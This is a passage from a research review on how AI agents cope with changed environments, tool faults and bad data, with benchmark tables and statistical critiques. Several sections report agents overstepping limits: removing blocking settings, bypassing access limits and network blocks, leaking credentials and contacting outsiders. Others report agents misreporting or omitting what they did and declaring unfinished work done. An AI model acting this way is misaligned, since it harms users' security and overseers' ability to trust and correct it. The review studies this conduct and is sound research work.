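| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half ordinary and half changed tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with the model stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

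Ordinary GRPO training added about 21 points on familiar tasks but only 4 on changed ones, which widened the gap. This is probably because the model is never penalized for relying on assumptions that always hold during training. However, the model still retained 20 percent of its familiar-task score on changed tasks, so training made it neither more fragile in relative terms nor better at adapting.

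Replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on new changed tasks and barely reduced success on familiar ones. Training on both versions of the same task worked slightly better. ECHO did nearly as well on changed tasks without training on any. This result fits the theorems linking robustness to knowledge of how the environment behaves, but one comparison with one small model is weak support.

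Rewarding the outward signs of adaptation worked less well. When the model was rewarded for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, it responded to 88.2 percent of failures with a diagnosis or revision within two commands, up from 31.5 percent. But its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 percent, and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0 to 41.2 percent.

### What AGNI leaves out

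AGNI discards any changed task that GPT-5.5 fails in all eight attempts, which limits how difficult the tests can be. This filter also makes GPT-5.5's scores hard to compare with those of the other models. Removing the tasks GPT-5.5 finds hardest raises its scores, but the changes may lower them because they target assumptions from its own attempts. The changes were still relevant to the other models, which used the altered component in more than 90 percent of their runs.

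GPT-5.5 also rated 72 percent of the changes as plausible in real use. Each task contains only one change and allows at most 32 turns, so the results provide little evidence about long jobs in which several things change.

Another limit is that an agent succeeds only by finishing the task. If a folder has become read-only, Singh and colleagues accept restoring write access as a good adaptation. In another task, a successful agent removed a system-wide setting that blocked it from downloading software packages. On a real computer, either restriction could be deliberate, like the lock on the Monday agent's folder, yet an agent that stopped to ask would fail the test. AGNI also discards a changed task if GPT-5.5 cheats on it even once, which removes some of the situations where an agent is most likely to use a bad workaround.

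Singh and colleagues tested seven models, the newest of which dates from July 2026. None was a Claude or Gemini model, and all were older than GPT-6 Astra. The best evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of test.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes how it works. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number needed by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100 percent means that the agent completed every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

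On the foundation's semi-private games, the best verified score by a frontier model rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July, set by GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. These results illustrate in practice the need for memory that Yamin and colleagues proved.

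Other scaffolds made even larger differences. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. NVIDIA (2026) used its AVO agent system with Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that model's score with OpenAI's own scaffold.

| Model | Score with a standard or baseline set-up | Score with another scaffold |
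|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% (Zeng and colleagues) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% (NVIDIA) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (OpenAI) |

The 95.4 percent is slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with an adapter for its provider. The winner of the foundation's competition, where entries can run offline, scored 72.56 percent.

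These results show that current agents can learn unfamiliar environments very well, but they don't measure robustness directly. The games have no familiar version, so there is no baseline success from which to calculate a retained share. The agent also has a clear reason to explore, since the whole game is new to it. In AGNI, the agent has a routine that normally works and no warning that it will fail this time. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that an agent would notice when a familiar routine stops working.

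### Four scaffolds on the same games

The largest differences between ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds come from different teams with different methods. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, made a closer comparison in October 2026. Four agents played the 25 public games with the same models:

- Baseline is a general-purpose coding agent with instructions to continue until it finishes.
- Stop-and-report has the same code, but its instructions encourage it to stop and report when it is unsure. A script then reminds it of its goal and tells it to continue, without offering any advice.
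- Scripted resets adds a script to Stop-and-report that restarts a level after the agent loses.
- Specialised also sorts observations by level and attempt, and requires the agent to keep a written description of how the game works.

The table gives each agent's average score, with its token use in brackets, in millions and weighted roughly by price. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

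| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Scripted resets | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 91.0% (18.0) | 93.3% (18.9) | 97.9% (26.3) |

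The four agents are in the same order in every row. None of the scaffolds supplied extra rules or solutions. The general agent already had the information that it should reset after losing, and it could organise its notes in any way. Moving the reset decision into a script still closed 34 to 60 percent of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent, so the general agent was not reliably using the information it had.

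The specialised scaffold's advantage over Baseline shrank from about 26 points with the weakest configuration to 8 with the strongest. Better models may need less help, but they also had less room for improvement. The specialised scaffold closed about four-fifths of the gap between Baseline and 100 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, compared with about a third with GPT-5.5 at high effort.

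The better agents also cost more in every row, and Rodionov did not compare agents at equal cost, so extra computation may explain part of their advantage. Most of the averages come from three complete runs of the 25 games, but the specialised agent's result with the strongest configuration comes from two. Rodionov discarded the third because an agent had tried to search the web through a route that should have been closed.

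Rodionov developed the Stop-and-report instruction on ARC-AGI-3, but it also raised average scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, the differences were small, some positive and some negative. Practice on seven tutorial mazes lowered Baseline's score from 50.9 to 46.7 percent with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but raised it from 60.4 to 62.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort.

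### CoinRun: the right skills for the wrong goal

An agent can also fail after a change without losing any of its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

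Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not have learned from experience which goal was right. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation. In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests. Agents trained where keys were scarce went on to collect more keys than they could use when keys became plentiful.

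Testers can't distinguish this failure from incompetence by success rate alone, because the agent misses the coin either way. They have to look at what the agent did instead. The failure is also hard for the agent to detect. Every jump in CoinRun works as expected, so a check for failed actions, like the one in Goel and colleagues' architecture, would not detect it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Random placement works for the same reason as training on AGNI's changed tasks, but it depends on the designer realising in advance that the coin and the end of the level are different goals. Language-model agents usually receive their goal in writing, which removes some of this ambiguity, but they can still settle for something that normally accompanies success. In one of AGNI's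 changed tasks, GPT-5.5 had to build a working login service. It confirmed that the program file existed and declared the job finished without starting the program, which would have crashed on launch.

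## Experiments that break an agent's tools and data

Four studies from 2026 broke the tools of language-model agents or gave the agents bad information, and their results seem to conflict. Most models coped with faults almost perfectly in one study, but faults cut the average score by 60 percent in another.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask an agent to change or cancel bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

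Each agent did every task five times in normal conditions. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

- Faults: each tool call had a 20 percent chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Formats: the tools used different field names, date styles and layouts for the same content, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- Wording: a language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.

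The score for each change is the retained share, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and format changes, but their scores for rewording varied widely. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's dashboard, calls this pattern counterintuitive, because one would expect a technical failure to do more harm than a casually worded request.

The GAIA results are slightly more mixed than the summary. Of the 12 agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Robustness on GAIA*, eight scored at least 0.93 for faults, eight for changed formats and two for rewording. But the lowest scores were 0.77 for faults, 0.67 for formats and 0.60 for rewording, so changed formats separated the weaker agents about as much as rewording did. The four agents with the lowest format scores all had baseline success rates below 35 percent. Low accuracy did not always mean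 low robustness, since the agent with the best average over the three changes answered only 37.8 percent of the questions correctly in normal conditions.

Rewording did less harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action anyway, while a similar misreading on GAIA can lead to a completely different web search. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

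### Why safety is not part of the average

The Princeton group averages consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. By this measure, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily.

Safety is scored separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. On τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount. A language model checks the record of each run for violations. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

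Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because rare disasters would barely change it. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint, which good scores elsewhere cannot offset. Suppose two agents score 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions. The first never breaks a rule. The second does so in one of every hundred tasks, always with the worst possible severity, so its safety score is 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the total, the agents would score 0.850 and 0.8475, even though the second would cause ten disasters over 1,000 tasks.

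### Changed tools and corrupted answers

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, August 2026) reported a much more pessimistic result. It tested seven models on 48 basic tasks with 16 simulated tools. Each task needs only one tool call, such as converting a unit or checking a permission. The study interfered at four points and averaged the success rates over three levels of severity.

| What they altered | Example | Average success |
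|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.9% |
| The tool's name or description | Two tools have confusingly similar descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | The request contains distracting details | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool | The service is temporarily unavailable | 68.8% |
| The data that the tool returned | A field with the answer is missing | 45.5% |

Across all four kinds of change, the models averaged between 66.4 and 76.6 percent. Every model did worst when the returned data was bad.

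Both studies suggest that renaming tools does agents little harm. Success stayed at 93.0 percent when only the tools' names changed, which fits the high format scores in the Princeton study. Confusion over names is also easy to fix. On 30 tasks with altered tool names and descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded at 21, but it succeeded at all 30 when the researchers listed familiar names next to the new ones.

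The hardest change removed some of the evidence from the tool's answer. Average success was only 14.2 percent, but some of these tasks were unfair. A person who checked 60 of them could recover at least part of the answer in 68 percent, and in 35 percent of the most severe ones. The seven models together solved one of the 48 most severe cases. An agent still had to produce the original answer to pass, so an agent that reported the missing data failed. The failures therefore include both real mistakes and cases where no correct answer was available.

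Combining faults lowered success further. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes. At medium severity, average success was 44.8 percent with both changes, compared with 62.1 percent with only the more harmful one. A real outage can easily involve such a pair, for example if a backup service has a different interface and older data.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes down to whether trying again helps. Suppose each tool call fails with probability 0.2, independently of earlier calls. The probability that three attempts all fail is

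0.2³ = 0.008

or 0.8 percent. If a task needs ten successful calls, an agent that never retries completes it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. An agent that makes up to three attempts at each call completes it with probability 0.992¹⁰, or about 92 percent. The second agent needs no understanding of what went wrong. It only has to follow a rule, and an ordinary script could do the same.

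If there is a 20 percent chance that the tool is down for the whole day, three attempts that day will all fail as often as a single attempt.

A third possibility is that 20 percent of calls return a wrong figure in the usual format. The agent gets no error message, so it has no reason to try again. Over ten calls, the chance that all the figures are right is back to 11 percent, even with an excellent retry rule.

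| Fault with a 20 percent chance | Failure with one attempt | Failure with up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Transient and independent | 20% | 0.8% |
| Permanent | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong data without an error | 20% | 20%, because the agent does not retry |

The faults in the Princeton study were almost ideal for retrying. Ninety percent were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors, which all produce an error message, and each new call had a fresh chance of working. Only 10 percent were damaged or missing data.

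The agents also met far fewer faults than the 20 percent suggests. According to the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software that injects a fault then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. The agent receives the fault only if all three fail, which has a probability of

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

In a run with ten tool calls, the agent has about an 81 percent chance of never seeing a fault. If it does see one and repeats the call, the second attempt fails only 2.1 percent of the time. The near-perfect fault scores are therefore weak evidence that models handle failures well, and almost no evidence of how they handle permanent ones. The researchers note that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in real use.

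### Faults that last

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and bases its faults on problems that people had reported. A language model sorted 57,240 online discussions from 1,774 open-source projects. Among the failures it could classify, 91.3 percent were permanent, 8.0 percent were intermittent, and 0.75 percent were transient. About 71 percent produced an explicit error, 19 percent gave wrong or malformed data, and 10 percent caused a delay or no response.

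These are shares of reports, not of failed calls. Few people report a server that was busy for two seconds, so permanent faults are surely over-represented. Iannillo and colleagues accept this and describe their mix of faults as a stress test.

In one experiment, agents built on two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks in three scaffolds. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. The average score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, it fell from 8.26 to 3.53, so most of the loss came from worse answers rather than crashes.

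The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one, though the data can't rule out a modest advantage for either. The scaffold that came with the benchmark lost about 0.9 points more than LangChain, a popular general-purpose scaffold. This difference was barely significant, and the benchmark's scaffold also received nearly four times as many faults per run because it called tools more often.

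The injector selects a fault when the agent first calls a tool. If the fault is permanent, it affects every later call to any tool. Switching to another tool is normally a good response to an outage, but it could not help in these runs.

Iannillo and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that agents "universally treat failures as transient". After a failure, the model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then tried again with a small change or turned to a similar tool. In the reasoning they examined, no model worked out whether a fault was permanent. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

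The agents seldom worked out when further calls were pointless, though it is probably too strong to say they universally failed to. They responded to 1,302 faulty calls by calling the same tool again 21 percent of the time, switching to another tool 57 percent of the time, and stopping tool use 22 percent of the time. Switching makes more sense than retrying if the first tool will stay broken. In one published excerpt, a model considered that it might lack permission and could stop, but then carried on.

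When asked, models can judge whether a faulty call is worth repeating. Zheng and colleagues required their agents to make this judgement explicitly, and the agents were right 94.9 percent of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because their models were different and their error messages may have been clearer. Still, making the agent classify each failure before it acts might be an easy improvement.

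The grading also penalised sensible behaviour. When a maps tool failed, one agent said it could not search, offered another approach and scored 0. Another agent lost access to a tool for finding conferences, answered from memory and scored 9.4. A third never called its unit converter, did the conversions itself and scored 9.3. Answers from memory may be correct, but a user who expects current data needs to know that they came from memory. Part of the 60 percent drop therefore reflects tasks that no tool could complete and honest answers that scored 0.

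### False information that causes no error

In AgentPerturb, published in October 2026, Xu and colleagues altered the information an agent starts with: the user's message, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. In each, they removed something, added something irrelevant or made something false, which gives 12 kinds of change. They did not make any tool fail during a run.

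The average relative losses of 22 and 26 percent had different main causes on the two benchmarks. Changes to the written procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon.

Visible faults can be easier for an agent to handle than hidden ones. With one model, Hunyuan-3-High, giving a tool a false description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points. An agent notices that a tool is missing and looks for a substitute, but a tool with a false description still runs and gives no error. There were only 19 cases of each kind, so these drops are net losses of four tasks and one task.

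Some of the damage doesn't appear in success rates. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite a change, it used 73 percent more tokens on average than in its normal successes. The median was almost the same, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase.

The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after completing the normal version. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, it used a corrupted value in the rest of its work. It did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that its instructions or data had changed. Because the audit covers only failures, it can't show how often agents notice bad information and recover. Still, the result differs greatly from AGNI, where GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 usually noticed that something was wrong.

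### Why the results differ

| Study | Main faults | How long they last | Error message? | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Timeouts, server errors, rate limits | New chance at every call | For 90% of faults | 0.77 to 1.00 on GAIA |
| Xu and colleagues | Missing, irrelevant or false information | Whole task | Often none | 0.78 and 0.74 on average |
| Zheng and colleagues | Altered names, requests, data and tool status | Whole task, which has one step | For some faults | 0.69 to 0.77 |
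| Iannillo and colleagues | Explicit errors, some wrong data | Mostly permanent | For 71% of faults | 0.40 on average |

The results fit the retry arithmetic. Agents' scores fell least when a fault was visible and short-lived, and most when it was permanent and affected every tool. Much of the apparent conflict between "agents handle faults well" and "faults cut scores by 60 percent" arises because the two claims describe different faults.

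The type of fault may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different models, tasks and ways of grading. For instance, Iannillo and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, while the Princeton group tested much stronger ones. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same tasks with transient, permanent and silent faults, all at the same rate.

### Unsafe conduct after harmless errors

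All these scores depend on whether an agent gets the right result despite a fault. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do on the way to a result. The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and simulated seven harmless errors, including a missing file, a nonexistent page, a lack of permission and a website that temporarily refuses further requests. The tests involved no attacker or malicious text.

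The researchers ran nine models in five scaffolds. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9 percent) contained at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two kinds of unsafe behaviour each. Some agents searched far beyond what the task required, through unrelated files or across a stranger's public websites. Others weakened security settings, bypassed access limits, or read and revealed private information. Some used a simulated email tool to try to contact outsiders without asking the user. Some misreported what they had found.

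The agent mentioned only about half of the serious behaviours in its final report. It left out 41 percent of the unsafe acts that succeeded, so a user might not know to reverse a changed security setting.

The errors seem to have caused this conduct. The researchers applied the same checks to 406 successful runs without errors and found one act of medium severity and none of high severity.

The 64.9 percent figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because it depends on the mix of errors and on what counts as unsafe. The missing web page accounted for more than half of the main GPT-5 runs with errors. A wide search of public websites for a missing file can count as medium severity, though some users might welcome it. A language model assigned the labels, and human experts agreed with it on 96.5 percent of the behaviours in a sample. A second language model agreed on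 whether a run contained serious misconduct in only 82 percent of cases. The coding agents also had full access to their simulated computers, which Jha and colleagues argue is how many people run them.

One of the seven errors was a web page that loaded normally but lacked the details the user wanted. It led to only four serious behaviours in 72 runs with the GPT-5 agents. A likely reason is that nothing blocked them. A visible error may be easier to recover from than a silent one, but it also gives the agent an obstacle to work around.

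### Persistence is not the same as sensible behaviour

Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as normal runs, and those with serious misconduct were longer still. This is only a correlation, since a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something unsafe. But it suggests a simple safeguard of ending runs that go on much longer than usual. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that preventing unsafe conduct this way made agents much less useful, since the persistence that leads to unsafe conduct also helps agents complete many tasks.

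In one run, an agent lacked permission to open a file. It found another way to get the value the user wanted and returned it, but exposed unrelated credentials in the process. A test that checks only the answer would count this as a successful recovery. In another run, an agent looking for a dataset received an ordinary web page, processed it as if it were the data, and reported meaningless findings as a successful analysis. A careless user would mistake this for success. Neither agent was sensible to persist, because each could have told the user what had gone wrong.

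Better models alone may not solve this. Five of the 13 kinds of misconduct, including wide searching and getting round access limits, were more common in OpenAI's newer and larger models. More reasoning effort did not reduce misconduct. The evidence on capability is limited, because most models had few runs and the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

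In a small pilot, the researchers varied persistence directly, using a mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 trials, half of them in this mode. With the mode on, serious behaviours rose from 39 to 52, and the number that succeeded rose from 26 to 35. In one goal-mode trial, the agent reached a missing page, stopped and wrote down what it had learned. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it got round a network block to look for a dataset that had never existed.

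## Experiments that compare architectures under the same faults

An agent's score on a fault test depends on its model, its prompts and chance as well as its architecture, so isolating the effect of architecture requires a comparison in which nothing else differs. Several groups have tried this since 2024. Some of their results are solid, but others stem from differences between the agents that have little to do with architecture.

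### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison keeps five things the same:

- Model: the same language model, with the same settings, makes the decisions in every architecture.
- Tasks: every architecture attempts the same tasks with the same information and tools.
- Faults: the same faults strike at the same points, and every architecture has a part that they can strike.
- Random seeds: a seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. Sharing it gives every architecture the same starting positions and the same timing of faults.
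- Attempts: every architecture gets the same number of retries and new plans.

It is difficult to expose different architectures to the same faults. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that error handling in the scaffold matters more than the size of the model, but the weaker scaffold in their comparison called tools more often and so met far more faults. The extra calls are a weakness for users, but they don't show that the scaffold handles each fault worse. It is therefore best to report both the number of faults per run and the share the agent recovers from.

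Changing only the architecture is also hard, because most published frameworks have one built in. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in teams of agents, works around this by building four team structures in a single codebase. The agents' names, the shared data and the log format stayed the same, and only the connections between agents and the way they took turns changed.

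### ReAct and Reflexion: could the difference be chance?

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared two common architectures for language-model agents. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. Both architectures were tested on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with the same tools and the same 20 tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight. In the runs with faults, about 17.5 percent of tool calls timed out, hit a rate limit or returned altered data.

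ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 percent). Gupta concludes that simpler architectures are more robust and that self-reflection may amplify faults.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, suppose that both architectures really recover equally often. The best estimate of their shared recovery rate is 73 out of 99, or 0.737. The standard error of the difference between them is then

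√(0.737 × 0.263 × (1/47 + 1/52)) ≈ 0.089

and the observed difference, measured in standard errors, is

*z* = (0.809 − 0.673) / 0.089 ≈ 1.5

Two equally good architectures would differ by at least this much about 13 percent of the time. Researchers usually want this probability below 5 percent, which requires a *z* of about 2. At the same recovery rates, that would have taken about 80 faults per architecture. The calculation also overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats all 99 faults as independent, although many came from the same few tasks.

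The success rates are also inconclusive. With Gemini and the original wording of the tasks, ReAct succeeded 97.5 percent of the time and Reflexion 96.3 percent, a difference of one run in 80. With heavily reworded tasks, the difference was three runs in 80. Every comparison favours ReAct, so Gupta's conclusion could be right, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

### Paired tests

Running two architectures on the same tasks with the same seeds and faults makes a small experiment more informative. If both succeed or both fail in a matched pair of runs, that pair gives no reason to prefer either, so McNemar's test counts only the pairs with different results. If the architectures are equally good, each is equally likely to succeed where the other fails. With 10 such pairs, a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would then have a probability of about 2 percent.

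When there are several runs per task, the experimenter can instead apply a sign-flip test to the difference in success rate between the two architectures on each task. If the architecture has no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test computes the average difference under every combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

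*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, uses the sign-flip test because a popular alternative, the bootstrap, is misleading with small samples. The bootstrap draws new samples at random from the observed tasks. If one architecture is better on all five tasks in an experiment, it is also better in every new sample, so the bootstrap gives a probability of zero that the result is due to chance. The sign-flip test gives 2 in 32, or about 6 percent, which is the lowest value it can give for five tasks, so an experiment of that size can never reach the usual 5 percent threshold, however large the differences are.

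### AEROS: sixteen attempts against three

Large differences between architectures can also mislead if some get more attempts than others. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot architecture in which one central agent makes every decision and calls on installable packages of skills. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that makes dumplings, cleans a table or fetches an object. They compared it mainly with imitations of two published designs: a behaviour tree, which runs a fixed arrangement of steps and retries, and ProgPrompt, which makes a new plan after a failure.

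The researchers raised the probability of a skill failing from 10 percent to 90 percent. At 90 percent, AEROS completed 82.3 percent of its tasks, while each of these other architectures completed 27.7 percent.

The systems compared with AEROS had far fewer chances to succeed. The behaviour tree was limited to three retries and the ProgPrompt imitation to three new plans, while AEROS could plan ten times, with further retries and recovery actions within each plan. A skill that fails 90 percent of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent, of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, which is almost exactly what the other systems scored. With sixteen attempts, the probability is 81.5 percent, close to AEROS's score. Assuming sixteen attempts also fits AEROS's results at lower failure rates.

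| Chance that a skill fails | AEROS | Formula with 16 attempts | Rivals | Formula with 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 99% | Above 99.9% | Below 90% | 87.5% |
| 70% | Above 99% | 99.7% | – | 65.7% |
| 80% | 97% | 97.2% | – | 48.8% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 27.7% | 27.1% |

Ten plans with one or two retries each are enough to allow sixteen attempts at a difficult step. The number of attempts can therefore explain the whole result, and the experiment gives no reason to expect AEROS to beat a behaviour tree that is allowed as many attempts. A fairer test would give every design the same number of attempts and measure how success rises with that number.

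The behaviour tree was also handicapped because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the imitation left out the recovery branches that the published design allows. Recovery was the most valuable part of AEROS. Without it, AEROS's average success at moderate failure rates fell from 100 to 91.7 percent, about the same as the behaviour tree's 92.7 percent.

Every design used simple rule-based planning, which made the comparison fairer because differences between language models could not affect the result. But the researchers tested only transient faults, and only in the skills. They note that if AEROS's central agent crashes, the whole robot stops.

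### Fixed plans and broken assumptions

More attempts don't help much if the plan itself has become wrong. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, tested this with a classic planning puzzle where a monkey must stack boxes to reach a banana. They ran six agents 100 times on each of 15 versions of the puzzle, with the same 300-step limit for every agent.

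In the ordinary version of the medium-difficulty task, the monkey climbs a small box and then a large one. In the changed version, the agent can't get the details of distant boxes, and a box may collapse to 50 to 70 percent of its height when the monkey climbs on it. A plan made at the start can fail because a box is no longer tall enough.

| Agent | How it plans | Ordinary version | Changed version | Retained share |
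|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No plan and no separate reasoning | 86% | 3% | 3% |
| MLDT | One plan at the start | 85% | 12% | 14% |
| ReAct | Reasoning before every action | 87% | 68% | 78% |
| OR | Reasoning when needed | 97% | 78% | 80% |
| ORN | The same, with notes | 81% | 72% | 89% |
| PlanORN | The same, with a plan that it can replace | 85% | 89% | 105% |

Basic, MLDT, ReAct and PlanORN were almost equal on the ordinary version, so baseline success can't explain why their results differed so much on the changed one. MLDT's fixed plan failed when its assumptions no longer held. But Basic, which had no plan, did even worse, so the fixed plan was not the only problem. Neither agent had a way to stop and reason about what had gone wrong. Both averaged about 20 steps, so they usually gave up early rather than running out of time.

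The comparison between ORN and PlanORN gives the cleanest evidence for replaceable plans, because the two differ only in the planning tool. The tool added 17 points on the changed version and 4 on the ordinary one. It also raised success from 39 to 66 percent on a hard version with no broken assumptions. MLDT scored zero on that hard version, so a fixed plan can also fail because the task is difficult.

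PlanORN succeeded 67 percent of the time when boxes could collapse but their details stayed visible, compared with 89 percent when the details were hidden as well. Hiding information should not make the puzzle easier, so the two versions probably differ in some other way, which is a reason for some caution about the results. PlanORN also used many more tokens than MLDT on the changed version, about 1.6 million per trial compared with about 110,000.

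### Alpha: a fault that only one design could suffer

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, followed the rule about random seeds more strictly than any of these studies. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and put it in a marked zone. The language model Llama-3 planned the movements in half the episodes, and a script planned them in the other half. Each Llama-3 episode had a matching script episode with the same seed, starting position and physics.

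The scripted planner succeeded in 48 of 75 episodes and the language model in 33. In all 15 pairs where the results differed, the planner succeeded and the model failed (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.0003). Breaking the results down by fault shows why this doesn't settle the comparison.

| Condition | Episodes per planner | Script succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
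| Outdated block position | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Movement beyond the arm's reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated position and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Damaged plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |

All 15 differences came from the damaged plans. The language model writes its plan as text, and a checker turns the text into instructions for the robot. The fault deleted parts of this text, so the checker rejected the plan. The script never writes its plan as text, so the fault couldn't affect it. In the other 60 episodes, both planners succeeded in 33, and no pair differed.

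A statistically significant result does not rule out this problem, because the test shows only that the results differ, not why. Joy also attributes the gap to the text format rather than the model's reasoning. Avoiding a fragile part is a real advantage, so the 48 to 33 result is relevant to someone choosing between these two systems. To find out which planner copes better with a damaged plan, an experimenter would have to damage something both planners produce, such as the list of movements each sends to the controller.

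The tie at 33 also doesn't show that the planners are equally robust, because none of the faults gave either one a chance to do better than the other. The outdated position was wrong by only 2.5 centimetres, which the gripper could tolerate. Both planners failed whenever a movement was unreachable. The seed determined whether the grip slipped, and neither planner could pick the block up again after a slip.

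Success rates also didn't reflect some differences in safety. When movements went beyond the arm's reach, the safety monitor recorded incidents at all three levels of severity with the language model, but only at the highest level with the script. But after the plan was damaged, the language model's robot didn't move, which counts as stopping safely. Alpha covers only one task and one older model, with five episodes at each level of severity.

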